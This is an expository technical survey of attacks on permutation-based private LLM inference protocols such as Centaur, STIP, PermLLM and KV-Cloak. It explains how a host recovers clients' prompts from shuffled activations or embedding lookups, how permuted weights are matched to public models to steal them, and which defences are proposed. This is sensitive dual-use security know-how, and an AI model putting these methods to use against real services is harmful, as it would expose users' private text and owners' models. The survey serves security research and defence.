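Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 web texts that were newer than the models' training data. They cut each text to at most 50 tokens. In the hardest test, they shuffled the features of every row separately and then shuffled the rows, as PermLLM does for softmax and LayerNorm. The table gives the share of prompts that the attack recovered without error.

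| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Without any shuffling, the attack recovered between 99.7 and 100 percent of prompts, so even the strongest shuffle tested lowered the recovery rate by only about two percentage points. The lowest rate, 97.6 percent, corresponds to roughly one failure in 2,000 tokens if all prompts had 50 tokens and the attack stopped at its first mistake. Many of the imperfect results still contained much of the original prompt.

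In the tests without shuffling, most errors came from the shortcut of trying likely tokens first. The language model that ranks the candidates can place a line break, a hyphen or an accidentally repeated word far down the list. The attacker may then accept a wrong token that falls below the threshold before reaching the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary and choosing the closest match would avoid these errors but require more computation.

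Thomas and colleagues ran only a few tests on prompts longer than 200 tokens, without shuffling, and the attack still recovered nearly all of them. They have not broken a shuffle that can move any number to any row and column. PermLLM uses that kind of shuffle for GELU, but Centaur does not use it anywhere.

Their conclusion that PermLLM is insecure does not apply to the protocol Zheng and colleagues describe, because only the user sees the shuffled activations in that protocol. The attack threatens a client's privacy when someone else does the computing, as the host does in Centaur.

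### Running the attack with permuted weights

The experiments used public models, so the attacker had the original weights. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published at the machine-learning conference ICML, also presents the attack for the "open-weights setting". *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a summary from Ritual, the researchers' organisation, refers readers to the paper for the extension to private weights in STIP and Centaur. The researchers based that extension on how the protocols work and did not test it on a running copy of either one.

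The argument is sound because a shuffled copy of the weights is still a working model. Let F(E) be the hidden states that the original model computes from an embedded text E. With the permuted weights, the host can start from Eπ and compute F(E)π. If the client's hidden states are H, the host has already reconstructed Hπ. The shuffle is the same on both sides, so the distance between the two is

‖F(E)π − Hπ‖₁ = ‖F(E) − H‖₁

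where ‖ ‖₁ is the L1 distance. The host can therefore compare candidates as if nobody had shuffled anything, and it does not even need to sort. This makes Centaur, with its single order for all rows, easier to attack than the shuffles in the experiments, which gave every row a different order.

In LLaMA, the permuted weights are all the host needs. GPT-2 also has biases for queries, keys and values, and the host has only random shares of these. But it can work around all three, as the formulas for attention show:

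- The key bias adds the same number to every score in a row, and softmax ignores such a constant. The host can leave it out.
- The value bias adds the same row of numbers to every token's weighted average, because the attention weights add up to one. The host can compute the attention output without this bias and compare it with the output it reconstructs for LayerNorm. The difference is the missing contribution.
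- The query bias b_Q changes the score for token j by b_Q·kⱼ, where the host can compute kⱼ. Once the host has found π₁ from the causal mask, it can compare its own scores with the client's. Each token after the first gives one linear equation for b_Q. A GPT-2 head has 64 features, so a text of 65 tokens normally gives enough equations.

Centaur's fixed-point arithmetic also adds rounding errors that the experiments did not include. The host could allow for them by simulating the protocol on its own texts to set its threshold, or by always choosing the closest token in the vocabulary.

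### Looking up the embeddings

The host has to embed a token to try it out. Thomas and colleagues write that both STIP and Centaur withhold the embedding table from the host and give it to the client. This is true of STIP, and they describe two ways the host can still get a shuffled copy. Many models reuse the embedding table as their output layer, so the host already has one. Otherwise, the host can collect shuffled embeddings from many queries to build its own table. It then has to work out which token each row stands for, much as in breaking a substitution cipher. Thomas and colleagues checked the embedding tables of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and found that no two rows become identical after sorting.

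Neither workaround is necessary in the ACL version of Centaur. Luo and colleagues list the permuted table W_Eπ among the weights that the host receives, and in their embedding algorithm, both servers multiply their shares by it. This allows a much simpler attack, which follows from the protocol's formulas but was not tested by either group.

Each row of the embedded text is the row of W_Eπ for one of the client's tokens. The host reconstructs these rows to compute the first LayerNorm. It also has W_Eπ, a table of every token's embedding shuffled in the same order, so it can identify each token by looking up its row in the table.

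In the small model from the earlier examples, the host's table contains (3, 1, 4) for "cough" and (2, 5, 8) for "fever". If the host reconstructs (2, 5, 8), the word is "fever". BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so finding the closest row for each token in a 128-token text takes about 3.9 million comparisons. A computer can do this almost instantly, without running any layer of the model.

The table's rows are in vocabulary order, so the lookup gives each token's number. The host needs the model's vocabulary list to turn these numbers into words. Every client has this list, and many models use a public one. Without the list, the host faces the same substitution cipher as in STIP.

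### How position vectors affect the lookup

The lookup works as described if the servers follow the printed algorithm, which leaves out each token's position. It also works for LLaMA, which rotates the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors to the embeddings. BERT and GPT-2, however, add a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first LayerNorm, so the host sees (e + p)π, where e is the embedding and p is the position vector.

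If the owner gives the host the permuted position vectors pπ, the host can subtract them and continue as before. If the owner instead keeps them and adds them to its own share, the host can still recover them by comparing two queries, because each position has the same vector in every query.

Suppose the first position has the shuffled vector (1, 0, 1). One client's text starts with "fever" and another's with "cough":

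| | Host sees |
|---|---|
| First query, "fever" | (2, 5, 8) + (1, 0, 1) = (3, 5, 9) |
| Second query, "cough" | (3, 1, 4) + (1, 0, 1) = (4, 1, 5) |
| Difference | (−1, 4, 4) |

The position vector cancels out of the difference. The host searches its table for two rows that differ by (−1, 4, 4) and finds that only "fever" minus "cough" fits. This identifies both words, and subtracting either embedding gives the position vector (1, 0, 1). From then on, the host can look up the first word of every query directly.

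BERT's vocabulary gives about 930 million ordered pairs of tokens to check for each position, and a graphics processor can check them quickly. Since every row has at least 768 numbers, a false match is very unlikely. The two texts must have different tokens at that position, but a busy host will soon see such a pair. The queries may come from different clients, since all clients share the same π and position vectors. BERT also adds one of two vectors to show whether a token belongs to the first or second part of a text pair, and the host can solve for each combination in the same way.

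### What the host learns from BERT and from replies

BERT has no causal mask, so every hidden state after the first attention step depends on the whole text, and the token-by-token attack does not work on these states. An attacker would have to guess all the tokens at once, and a 128-token text has about 10⁵⁷⁴ possibilities. A reader of Thomas and colleagues might therefore conclude that Centaur still protects the clients of a BERT model.

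That conclusion is wrong because the embedding lookup uses values from before the first attention step, when each row still depends on only one token and its position. The lookup works whether or not the later layers use information from both directions. In the hospital example, the software company would probably use a BERT-like model to sort the letters, and the cloud provider could read them.

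Luo and colleagues' own attacks missed this leak because they did not target the input to the first LayerNorm.

The host can also work out BERT's answer without using its share of the final scores, which is random. It knows the output of tanh in the pooling layer, so if it also has the final weights in the form W_Cπ, it can do the last multiplication alone and get the scores, apart from any fixed bias. Shuffling the rows of W_C would hide which diagnosis each score stands for, but a host that can read the letters could probably guess.

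When the model generates text, the lookup exposes the reply as well as the prompt. Centaur has no cache of keys and values, so each time the model adds a token, the host sees the embeddings of the prompt and of every token generated so far. Every token of the reply except the last passes through the embedding layer, and the host can compute the last token's scores from the final hidden state.

If the owner could hide the first LayerNorm's input, that would stop the lookup but not the attack on text generators, which works on any layer. For BERT, the host could still train a network to recover the text, using activations from its own copy of the model, though nobody appears to have measured how well this would work.

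### How many shuffles look different

The attacks succeed despite the huge number of possible permutations because many permutations can look the same to an attacker. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates this with texts that repeat a single token.

A block of three tokens has 3! = 6 possible orders. All six look different for "cough fever pain", but "pain pain cough" has only three distinguishable orders and "pain pain pain" has only one. An attacker who chose "pain pain pain" therefore sees no change, whichever of the six permutations the system uses. Yi and colleagues conclude that security depends on how many shuffles produce different results for the attacker's chosen text, rather than the total number of shuffles.

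They used this to break KV-Cloak, a method for protecting stored keys and values. KV-Cloak divides the stored data into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and shuffles the rows within each block into a new order. It also adds a marker to one row, so an authorised server can undo the shuffle, and mixes the rows and columns with secret matrices. Unlike the shuffle, the marker and the matrices stay the same across many requests.

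For a block of 16 identical tokens, the 16! shuffles (about 2 × 10¹³) produce only 16 different results, one for each position of the marker. If sᵢ and sⱼ are two columns of the secret matrix that mixes the rows, and a is the marker, then the difference between two of these results is

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

The repeated token cancels out, leaving only the secrets. An attacker who collects all 16 results can solve for the marker and both matrices, then use them to decode other people's blocks.

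With blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker should need about 54 blocks, or roughly 870 repeated tokens, on average to see all 16 results. In tests with 100 different sets of secrets, a text of 512 tokens was never enough, 1,024 tokens worked in 60 cases, and 2,048 worked in all 100. Yi and colleagues then tried the attack on 3,000 real chatbot prompts and 11 public models with up to 32 billion weights, and correctly recovered every token in every complete block.

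The attack reveals which tokens a block contains but not their order. A language model trying to restore the order put only 29 percent of tokens in the right position and reconstructed one prompt in 602 exactly. Given the surrounding sentence and a list of 100 possible passwords, card numbers, medical record numbers or similar values, the attack still used the unordered tokens to pick the right value 97.5 percent of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

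Yi and colleagues also sent repeated-token texts through PermLLM's LayerNorm protocol. PermLLM shuffles the features in each row separately, so the results looked different every time. Once they sorted each row, they found only as many distinct arrangements as there were rows, because all the rows were identical except the one for a marker that opens the text, and the shuffle could only change where that row appeared. This confirms that PermLLM's row shuffle has far fewer distinguishable outcomes than the factorial of the number of rows.

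They did not recover any text from PermLLM or test Centaur, and they note that each design would need its own method for finding the secrets. To try repeated tokens on Centaur, a host would have to submit them as a client, and the owner would then simply give it π.

The same counting method still applies to the host's ordinary view of Centaur, where all d! orderings of a hidden state are the same after sorting.

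## Whether permuted weights hide the model

The model owner might want the permutations to keep the cloud host from learning the original weight matrices, or to keep the host from using the model without permission, for instance by selling access to the host's own customers. Luo and colleagues argue only that the permutations achieve the first, estimating a 1 in d! chance of recovering the originals. A company whose main asset is a trained model probably cares more about unauthorized use, which the permutations do nothing to prevent.

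### A shuffled network computes the same function

A network with two weight matrices is enough to show why. It has two input features, three hidden numbers and two outputs, with ReLU between the matrices. The permutation π swaps the two features, and π₂ moves the last hidden number to the front.

```
        1   2                    1   0
W₁  =   3  −1      π₂ᵀW₁π  =     2   1
        0   1                   −1   3

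W₂  =   1   0   2      πᵀW₂π₂  =   0   2   1
        2   1   0                  2   1   0
```

| Step | Original weights | Permuted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| After the first matrix | 9, −1, 4 | 4, 9, −1 |
| After ReLU | 9, 0, 4 | 4, 9, 0 |
| After the second matrix | 17, 18 | 18, 17 |

Anyone who holds the two permuted matrices can compute the right outputs, in swapped order, without knowing π or π₂.

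Centaur's host can use the permuted model without undoing the permutations. The rows of its embedding table W_Eπ are in vocabulary order, so it can look up an ordinary token. The permutations cancel from layer to layer, and the output matrix W_Cπ gives the scores in their original order. If the owner shuffled the outputs as well, the host could work out the shuffled order by running a few texts with obvious answers and checking which score was highest.

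The host lacks at most a few parts of the model. LLaMA has no position vectors and no biases for queries, keys and values, so its host has the whole model. For BERT-base, the missing biases are 27,648 numbers out of about 110 million. The host can work them out from the activations it sees or train them on its own texts.

The host can also fine-tune its copy. Permuting the weights permutes their gradients in the same way, and the usual optimizers update each weight separately. Training the permuted model therefore produces a permuted version of the model the owner would get by training the original on the same data.

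Yuan and colleagues tested the equivalence on models with 4 million to 70 billion weights, using 10,000 samples for each. The permuted and original models made the same top prediction every time. They present this as evidence that STIP does not reduce accuracy, but it also means that the host has a fully working copy of the model.

They acknowledge this problem and call it "model functionality leakage". In STIP, a host that obtains a client's access, perhaps by deception, can run the model on any text. Without that access, it has neither the embedding table nor π. In Centaur, the host doesn't need a client's access, because the model owner gives it the embedding table in matching order.

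Yuan and colleagues also tried to repair a permuted GPT-2 by training it, as an attacker without π might. Training all the weights left a perplexity of at least 919, compared with 538 for a new model trained from random weights. Training only an extra linear layer after the embedding left perplexity above 11,000. The second result is weak evidence of security because that layer could be set to π itself, which would put the input in the right order. In another of their tests, a linear layer easily learned the shuffle from pairs of original and permuted embeddings, though Centaur's host doesn't need such training.

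### What a shuffle leaves unchanged

The host can also study the weights without running them. Permuting a matrix preserves several of its properties:

| Property | Why it survives | What the host can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The values in the matrix | They only change places | Their range, their average and how many are near zero |
| Singular values | Reordering coordinates does not change lengths | How well a simpler matrix could replace this one |
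| W_E W_Eᵀ | π cancels | How similar the model considers any two tokens |
| W_Q W_Kᵀ | π cancels | How the weights for each query feature relate to those for each key feature |

A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretching.

The similarities between tokens are the easiest to interpret. The earlier two-word vocabulary has the rows (1, 4, 3) for "cough" and (5, 8, 2) for "fever". Their product is 5 + 32 + 6 = 43. The host has (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 8), whose product is 6 + 5 + 32 = 43. In general,

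(W_Eπ)(W_Eπ)ᵀ = W_E ππᵀ W_Eᵀ = W_E W_Eᵀ

BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens has about 466 million pairs. The host could use these pairs to list the terms that the software company's model treats as most similar to each medical term in its vocabulary.

The product W_Q W_Kᵀ means less by itself, because attention scores depend on W_QᵀW_K, which the host has in shuffled order. Combining it with the embedding table removes the shuffle:

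(W_Eπ)(W_Qπ)ᵀ(W_Kπ)(W_Eπ)ᵀ = W_E W_Qᵀ W_K W_Eᵀ

If the host uses the rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to one head, it gets a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. In the first layer, these scores show roughly which words that head connects, ignoring positions, biases and normalisation.

The permutations hide the original order of the weights, but that order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, and if the owner had started with the same numbers in another order, it would have ended with the same model in that order. Keeping π secret therefore conceals which of many equivalent arrangements the owner has.

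Yuan and colleagues measured the distance correlation between the original and permuted weights of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. It averaged 0.062, compared with 0.76 when they multiplied each weight by a random number. The low correlation shows that a permuted weight is a poor predictor of the original weight in the same position. However, a model with a correlation this low can still work perfectly for the host.

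### Matching columns with a public model

The original order does become useful if the host has something to compare it with. Many companies start from a public model and train it further on their own data. Yuan and colleagues built both of their services this way, the campus chatbot and the car assistant.

Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so the columns of the private model stay close to those of the public one. Suppose the owner of the two-word model had started from a public model with slightly different embeddings. The host compares the public columns with the columns of W_Eπ:

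| Feature | Public values for "cough" and "fever" | Closest column of W_Eπ | Its position in W_Eπ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1, 4.9 | 1, 5 | second |
| Second | 4.0, 8.2 | 4, 8 | third |
| Third | 2.9, 2.1 | 3, 2 | first |

The last column of this table is the permutation π. For BERT-base, the host would compare 768 columns with 768 others. Each column has 30,522 entries, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

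Once the host knows π, it can restore the order of every matrix that π alone shuffles. Undoing π in the first feed-forward matrix, π₂ᵀW₁π, leaves only its rows out of order. The host can match these rows with the public model's to find π₂, and then put the original weights back in place. The public model also provides a good first guess for the missing biases.

Nobody appears to have run this attack on Centaur, but several groups have tested it on related systems that run a company's model on a customer's device. In these systems, a secure enclave handles the light operations, and an ordinary graphics processor computes the large matrix products using disguised weights. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists several designs that disguise the weights only by permuting their columns. Other designs also multiply each column by a secret number.

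The ArrowMatch attack compares the directions of columns, meaning the proportions between their entries. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so the attack works on both kinds of disguise. It pairs each disguised column with the public column closest in direction, then adjusts the lengths by training on a small amount of data. The attacker gets this data by querying the model and needs less than 1 percent as much data as the owner used.

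Wang and colleagues tested five ways of disguising weights on language and image models, including BERT and GPT-2, and matched columns with over 98 percent accuracy. The stolen models did 1.67 times as well as models built from queries alone, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the undisguised weights, so the disguises made almost no difference.

In those systems, an attacker must match the disguised weights to the public model's to get a working model, because the enclave undoes the disguise after each matrix product. Centaur's host already has a working model. Matching would also reveal the weights' original order, so the host could subtract the public weights to see what the owner had changed, and could use add-ons that other developers have made for the public model.

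*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) described the same idea before ArrowMatch, in an attack on neural networks that hide their weights by shuffling them and adding numbers to them. After removing the added numbers, the attack matches each set of weights to the closest set in the public model. This recovered over 95 percent of the original positions.

Shuffling the rows as well as the columns is not a reliable defence. An attacker can sort the values within each row, which removes the effect of the column order, and then match the sorted rows with those of the public model. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on AloePri, a ByteDance system that hides a client's text by secretly renumbering an open model's vocabulary, and that also adds noise to the weights. On a model with 14 billion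 weights, halving the recommended noise in the embedding table let the attacker recover over 30 percent of the client's tokens. Lin and colleagues explain that with so little noise, the original and disguised weights differ by little more than row and column permutations.

Changing the permutations regularly, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, does not stop the matching either. Each new set of weights contains the same columns, so the host can match them with the public model again or with the previous set. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Collapse, an attack that exploits such changes. It aligns the columns of several differently disguised copies, then combines the copies to remove other disguises, such as numbers the owner added to the weights. In tests on models with up to 1.5 billion weights,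 it broke several recent designs.

One of these designs was ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues had proposed as a defense against their own attack. It changes the direction of every column by adding multiples of one secret column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents another attack on ArrowCloak, which estimates what the disguised columns have in common, removes it, and matches the remainder with the public model. The attack needs no queries or training data.

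All these attacks require the attacker to know which public model the owner started from. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker can identify it with standard fingerprinting methods. Centaur makes this easy because the host can compare token similarities or singular values with those of public models before it knows any permutation.

Yuan and colleagues dismissed the case of an attacker who already knows the original weights, because that attacker would have nothing left to steal. But if the owner started from a public model, an attacker knows the weights approximately, which is enough to find the permutation, and the owner still has its own improvements to protect.

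### What stays hidden, and from whom

| Party | What it has | Can it run the model alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Client | π and the answers to its own queries | No |
| Cloud host | Nearly all the weights, in shuffled order | Yes |
| Intruder who copies the host's files | The same weights | Yes, apart from any missing biases |

Centaur hides the model's weights from clients, who never see a weight matrix or an activation. This helps an owner whose main worry is that customers will copy the model, although a client can still train an imitation on the answers it receives. The same is true of an ordinary cloud service.

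The permutations hide only the weights' original order from the host, whose copy of the model works just as well without it. If the owner trained its model from scratch and published nothing, the host has no reference copy, so the order may stay secret indefinitely.

An intruder might not have the activations that the host uses to work out missing biases, but it could train the biases instead, or take them from the public model if there is one.

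### Extracting weights from shuffled activations

In other protocols, such as PermLLM, the client receives no weights but computes the nonlinear functions on shuffled activations. The provider draws a new permutation each time. Li and colleagues (2026) show how a client could still reconstruct the weights.

A linear layer turns inputs X into outputs XWᵀ, so if the activations were always in the same order, a client that saw enough inputs and outputs could solve for W. It would need at least as many examples as the layer has input features, which is up to 3,072 for the smallest GPT-2, and each query gives it one example per layer. But with a new shuffle each time, the client does not know which number in one example corresponds to which number in the next.

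The client can solve this by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The activations then differ only slightly each time, because truncation, the step that rescales fixed-point numbers after a multiplication, makes random errors in the last binary digit. With 18 binary digits after the point, the default in the framework SecretFlow-SPU, each error is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004.

Suppose the client sees these rows, with the differences enlarged for readability:

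| | Shuffled activations |
|---|---|
| First query | 0.812, −0.305, 1.447 |
| Second query, same prompt | 1.448, 0.812, −0.306 |
| Second query, rearranged to match the first | 0.812, −0.306, 1.448 |

Li and colleagues treat this as an *assignment problem*, in which every number in one row is paired with a number in the other so that the sum of squared differences is as small as possible. They solve it with the standard Hungarian algorithm. For single numbers, sorting both rows and pairing them in order gives an equally good result.

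After alignment, all the examples for a layer are in the order of one reference query. The client does not know this order, but it does not need to. If π is the order of the inputs and π′ that of the outputs, solving the equations gives

π′ᵀWπ

which is a permuted weight matrix that works like the original. The client uses the same reference query for every layer, so the shuffles cancel from one layer to the next.

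The small differences between queries also reveal information about the weights. Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the client sees y = 13 for the input (2, 3) and y = 13.002 for (2.001, 3). The first input grew by 0.001 and the output by 0.002, so w₁ is 2. The first query then gives w₂ = (13 − 4)/3 = 3.

This calculation is very sensitive to errors. If the second output were off by only 0.0005, the client would get 1.5 or 2.5 for w₁. Li and colleagues therefore used 16 times as many queries as the largest layer has inputs, which came to 32,768 for the small research model Pythia-70m and 49,152 for GPT-2. (The paper prints 49,512, apparently with two digits swapped.) They also ignored combinations of inputs that varied too little to give reliable information.

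### Results and limits

In the feed-forward layers that Li and colleagues checked, the attack correctly aligned at least 97 percent of the activations. At 18 bits, it mismatched about two of GPT-2's 3,072 feed-forward activations per query. Most mismatches had little effect because they swapped nearly equal values.

With more binary digits, the activations differ less between queries, which makes the alignment easier but can make the equations harder to solve. In some layers, the attack recovered the weights more accurately with 14 digits than with 18.

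The next table gives perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The fine-tuning took at most six minutes. Li and colleagues do not say which text they used. If it came from the same collection, some of the improvement may be due to training on similar articles rather than repair of the stolen weights.

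They estimate that the queries cost under one dollar for each model, assuming the prices of an ordinary OpenAI service and one-word replies. A provider that runs a cryptographic protocol for every token would have to charge more, and it might notice a client that sent the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

The attack becomes less accurate as models grow, because each layer has more unknown weights per output. Of the two models tested, the stolen copy of Pythia-70m had a perplexity 40 percent above the original's, while the stolen copy of GPT-2 had more than double the original's. GPT-2 has only 124 million weights, and Li and colleagues expect stolen copies of larger models to be worse. A poor copy could still save an attacker much of the cost of training.

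PermLLM would be harder to attack than the tests suggest. The perplexity results assume that the client sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, but in PermLLM the queries, keys and values stay secret-shared, so the client cannot solve for their weights one matrix at a time.

Li and colleagues adapted the attack to this case by solving for products of matrices. They recovered the combined value and output weights, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They left the combined query and key weights, which have 768² = 589,824 unknowns per head in GPT-2, for future work. Without these weights, the client does not have a complete model.

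PermLLM uses floating-point numbers, which need no fixed-point truncation, but rounding could also make repeated queries differ. At the size of PermLLM's masking noise, a 32-bit floating-point number has a rounding error of up to 2⁻¹⁸, the same as in the tests. Whether PermLLM's errors would be as useful to an attacker is untested.

Even a partial attack matters for PermLLM, because only the shuffle protects the provider's weights from a client that sees the activations. The provider can no longer rely on the number of possible permutations or on drawing a new one each time.

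The attack changes little for Centaur. The client cannot carry it out because it sees no activations. The host does see them, but it has no reason to try because the owner has already given it the permuted weights π′ᵀWπ, which have no reconstruction errors.

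## Changes proposed to close the leaks

Centaur's shuffled activations let the cloud host read the client's text, and its permuted weights give the host a working copy of the owner's model. Most proposed remedies address only the first leak. Nobody appears to have built any of them into Centaur, but the protocol's formulas show what most of them would achieve.

### New permutations for every query

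The owner uses the same π for every query, so the host can compare queries, and one dishonest client can expose all the others by giving π to the host. The owner could eliminate both problems by drawing a new π for each query.

However, π determines the order of the weights, so the owner would have to resend the whole model for each query. For GPT-2 Large, this would take about four minutes on a 100-megabit link. The host could still read the text by looking up each embedding in the table it had just received, because the new weights and activations have the same order.

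The servers could instead leave the weights unchanged and, as in PermLLM, give each row a new order only while the host computes a nonlinear function. This would require extra messages. The host would then have to sort the rows before comparing them, but Thomas and colleagues showed that sorting defeats this shuffle too. Zheng and colleagues name the "non-standard security assumption" behind random permutation as PermLLM's main limitation.

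Using a new feature order for each query does help if the owner keeps BERT's position vectors secret. The host can no longer find these vectors by subtracting one query's row from another's, because the features are in different orders. But the same token in the same position still produces the same sorted values in every query, so the host can try to identify tokens by how often each set of values occurs.

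When Yi and colleagues replaced all of KV-Cloak's secrets, not just the shuffle, an attacker using the old estimates recovered only 0.412 percent of tokens. Recovery returned to 100 percent after the attacker sent new test texts and repeated the calculation. They propose replacing the shuffle with standard authenticated encryption, which hides stored data and detects tampering. This works for storage but not for Centaur, whose host has to compute on the activations.

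The stronger shuffle, which mixes the numbers from all the rows together, remains unbroken, and Thomas and colleagues expect that someone may propose a protocol revealing only activations shuffled this way. Only GELU can be computed on such activations, so the servers would have to compute softmax and LayerNorm on shares. For BERT-large on a local network, Puma took 177 seconds to compute those two functions, far longer than Centaur takes for a whole inference.

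The stronger shuffle also loses its advantage when a text generator stores its keys and values. The model then processes one new token at a time, so there is only one row to shuffle, and the host can undo that shuffle by sorting. The host would still need to know the earlier tokens to test its guesses.

### Noise and lower precision

Thomas and colleagues also tried to blur the hidden states so that the right token would no longer stand out. They tested three changes to Gemma-2-2B:

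- adding random noise to every feature of the embedded text, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1
- putting a random embedding in front of the text, which alters the later hidden states through attention
- storing the weights with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16

The next table shows how much of the text the attack recovered from the most vulnerable of six layers, measured by ROUGE-L over 1,000 prompts. The last column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a test of language, reasoning and mathematics, with the unchanged model's score set to 100. Scores slightly above 100 are due to random variation.

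| Percent | No shuffle | Features shuffled | Features and rows shuffled | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 101.4 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 91 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Random embedding in front | 93 | 19 | 19 | 102.9 |
| 8-bit weights | 89 | 75 | 73 | 97.6 |
| 4-bit weights | 88 | 83 | 71 | 92.2 |

Noise of 0.01 combined with a shuffle stops the attack with no measurable drawback. Thomas and colleagues call it a potential solution for STIP and Centaur, but warn that an extended attack might still succeed. In the abstract of their conference paper, *Hidden No More*, however, they say that the attack remains effective against "various permutation and noise-based defenses". The table supports this for noise without a shuffle and for lower precision, but not for noise with a shuffle.

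The column without a shuffle applies to Centaur, because its host can compare activations without sorting them. Noise of 0.01 would therefore probably leave most of the text readable.

Sorting matters because it brings wrong candidates closer to the observed row, so a little noise is enough to confuse them with the right one. Without sorting, noise has much less effect. Suppose the embeddings of two tokens are a distance D apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The wrong token looks closer only if a standard normal variable exceeds

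D / 2σ

For D = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is five standard deviations, or a chance of about one in 3.5 million. But that much noise already ruins Gemma's answers.

Centaur would need both noise and a new order for every row it reveals. The owner can add the noise to its own share of the embedded text without sending a message. Because Centaur has no cache, the owner must reuse the same noise for every token of a reply. Otherwise the host could average it out, since averaging 100 copies with different noise reduces the noise to a tenth.

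### Dividing the tokens among several hosts

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that avoids showing any one host the whole text. It relies on the fact that attention is the only part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each layer has three steps:

1. Each *token node* holds the hidden states of some of the tokens and computes their queries, keys and values.
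2. For every pair of token nodes, an *attention node* takes the queries from one and the keys and values from the other, and computes that part of the attention.
3. The token nodes combine the partial results and compute the rest of the layer.

Combining the results requires more than a simple average, because softmax divides by a total over all tokens. Each attention node therefore also sends the sum of its exponentials. Suppose a token's scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the values are 10, 20 and 30:

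| | First attention node | Second attention node |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 1 | 0 |
| Values | 10, 20 | 30 |
| Weighted average of its values | 12.69 | 30 |
| Sum of exponentials | 10.11 | 1 |

The token node computes (10.11 × 12.69 + 1 × 30) / 11.11 = 14.25, the same result as ordinary attention. In practice, the attention nodes also send their largest scores to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. The nodes do all of this with ordinary numbers, without shares or approximations.

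The security argument is that a node with missing rows cannot guess the text one token at a time. Suppose three token nodes take turns receiving two tokens each from a ten-token text, so the first node has tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To use the hidden state of token 7, it has to guess all the missing tokens together. Thomas and colleagues count five unknown tokens, which gives about 10²⁷ combinations for Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. But the node receives the embedding of token 7 at the start, so only four tokens are unknown, which still leaves about 4 × 10²¹ combinations.

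An attacker would try the most likely candidates first. If a language model ranked them as well as in the original attack, finding four missing tokens would take only about 100 million tries, so small gaps are risky. With groups of eight tokens on eight nodes, 56 tokens are missing between one group and the next, which makes even this faster search infeasible.

In a post also titled *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues report testing attacks that train a model to fill in the gaps. Using hidden states from the first layer, the attacks reached a ROUGE-L score of 70 percent when single tokens were spread over four nodes, and 22 percent when groups of eight tokens were spread over eight nodes. Attention nodes are more exposed because they receive tokens from two token nodes. Splitting each node's tokens into four smaller sets for attention lowered the score for attacks on attention nodes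 to 24 percent.

Every token node can still read its own tokens. If the hospital split a 128-token letter among eight nodes, each would read two passages of eight tokens, and one of these could contain the patient's name or diagnosis.

Cascade is fast because it does so little extra work. The table gives times for 128 tokens over a long-distance network.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | Data sent, BERT-large |
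|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.09 s | 0.27 s | not listed |
| Cascade, four token nodes | 0.59 s | 1.57 s | 0.10 GB |
| Cascade, eight token nodes | 0.74 s | 1.58 s | 0.20 GB |
| Puma | 33.9 s | 73.7 s | 27.2 GB |
| MPCFormer | 55.3 s | 141.2 s | 32.6 GB |

Eight token nodes need 64 attention nodes, or 1,024 if each set of tokens is split into four. The test with eight token nodes ran on 18 machines, so some machines must have filled several roles. In a real deployment, no operator could be allowed to control roles that together covered too much of the text. Finding enough independent operators would be much harder than finding the two that Centaur needs.

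Thomas and colleagues do not claim provable security for Cascade. Cascade assumes that every node knows the model's weights, so it suits open models but not those whose owners want to keep the weights private.

### Renumbering tokens and mixing features

ByteDance's AloePri system is for a client that rents a host to run an open model. Before the first query, the client disguises the weights and uploads them. The client then uses a secret table to replace every token in its text with another, and the model's output is encoded with the same table.

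The host knows the original model, so it could work out the code by matching the rows of the two embedding tables. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues add noise to each row and multiply the result by a secret *key matrix* P. The next weight matrix W contains a matching matrix Q, with PQ = I, so the key cancels:

(xP)(QW) = xW

A permutation matrix is a special case of this, but AloePri's key matrices mix the features instead of only moving them. For example:

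```
      1 1 0          1 −1  1
P  =  0 1 1     Q =  0  1 −1
      0 0 1          0  0  1
```

This P turns "cough", (1, 4, 3), into (1, 5, 7) and "fever", (5, 8, 2), into (5, 13, 10). Sorting no longer reveals which row is which, because P changes the values. The real key matrices also lengthen each row, which allows many different keys to cancel each other.

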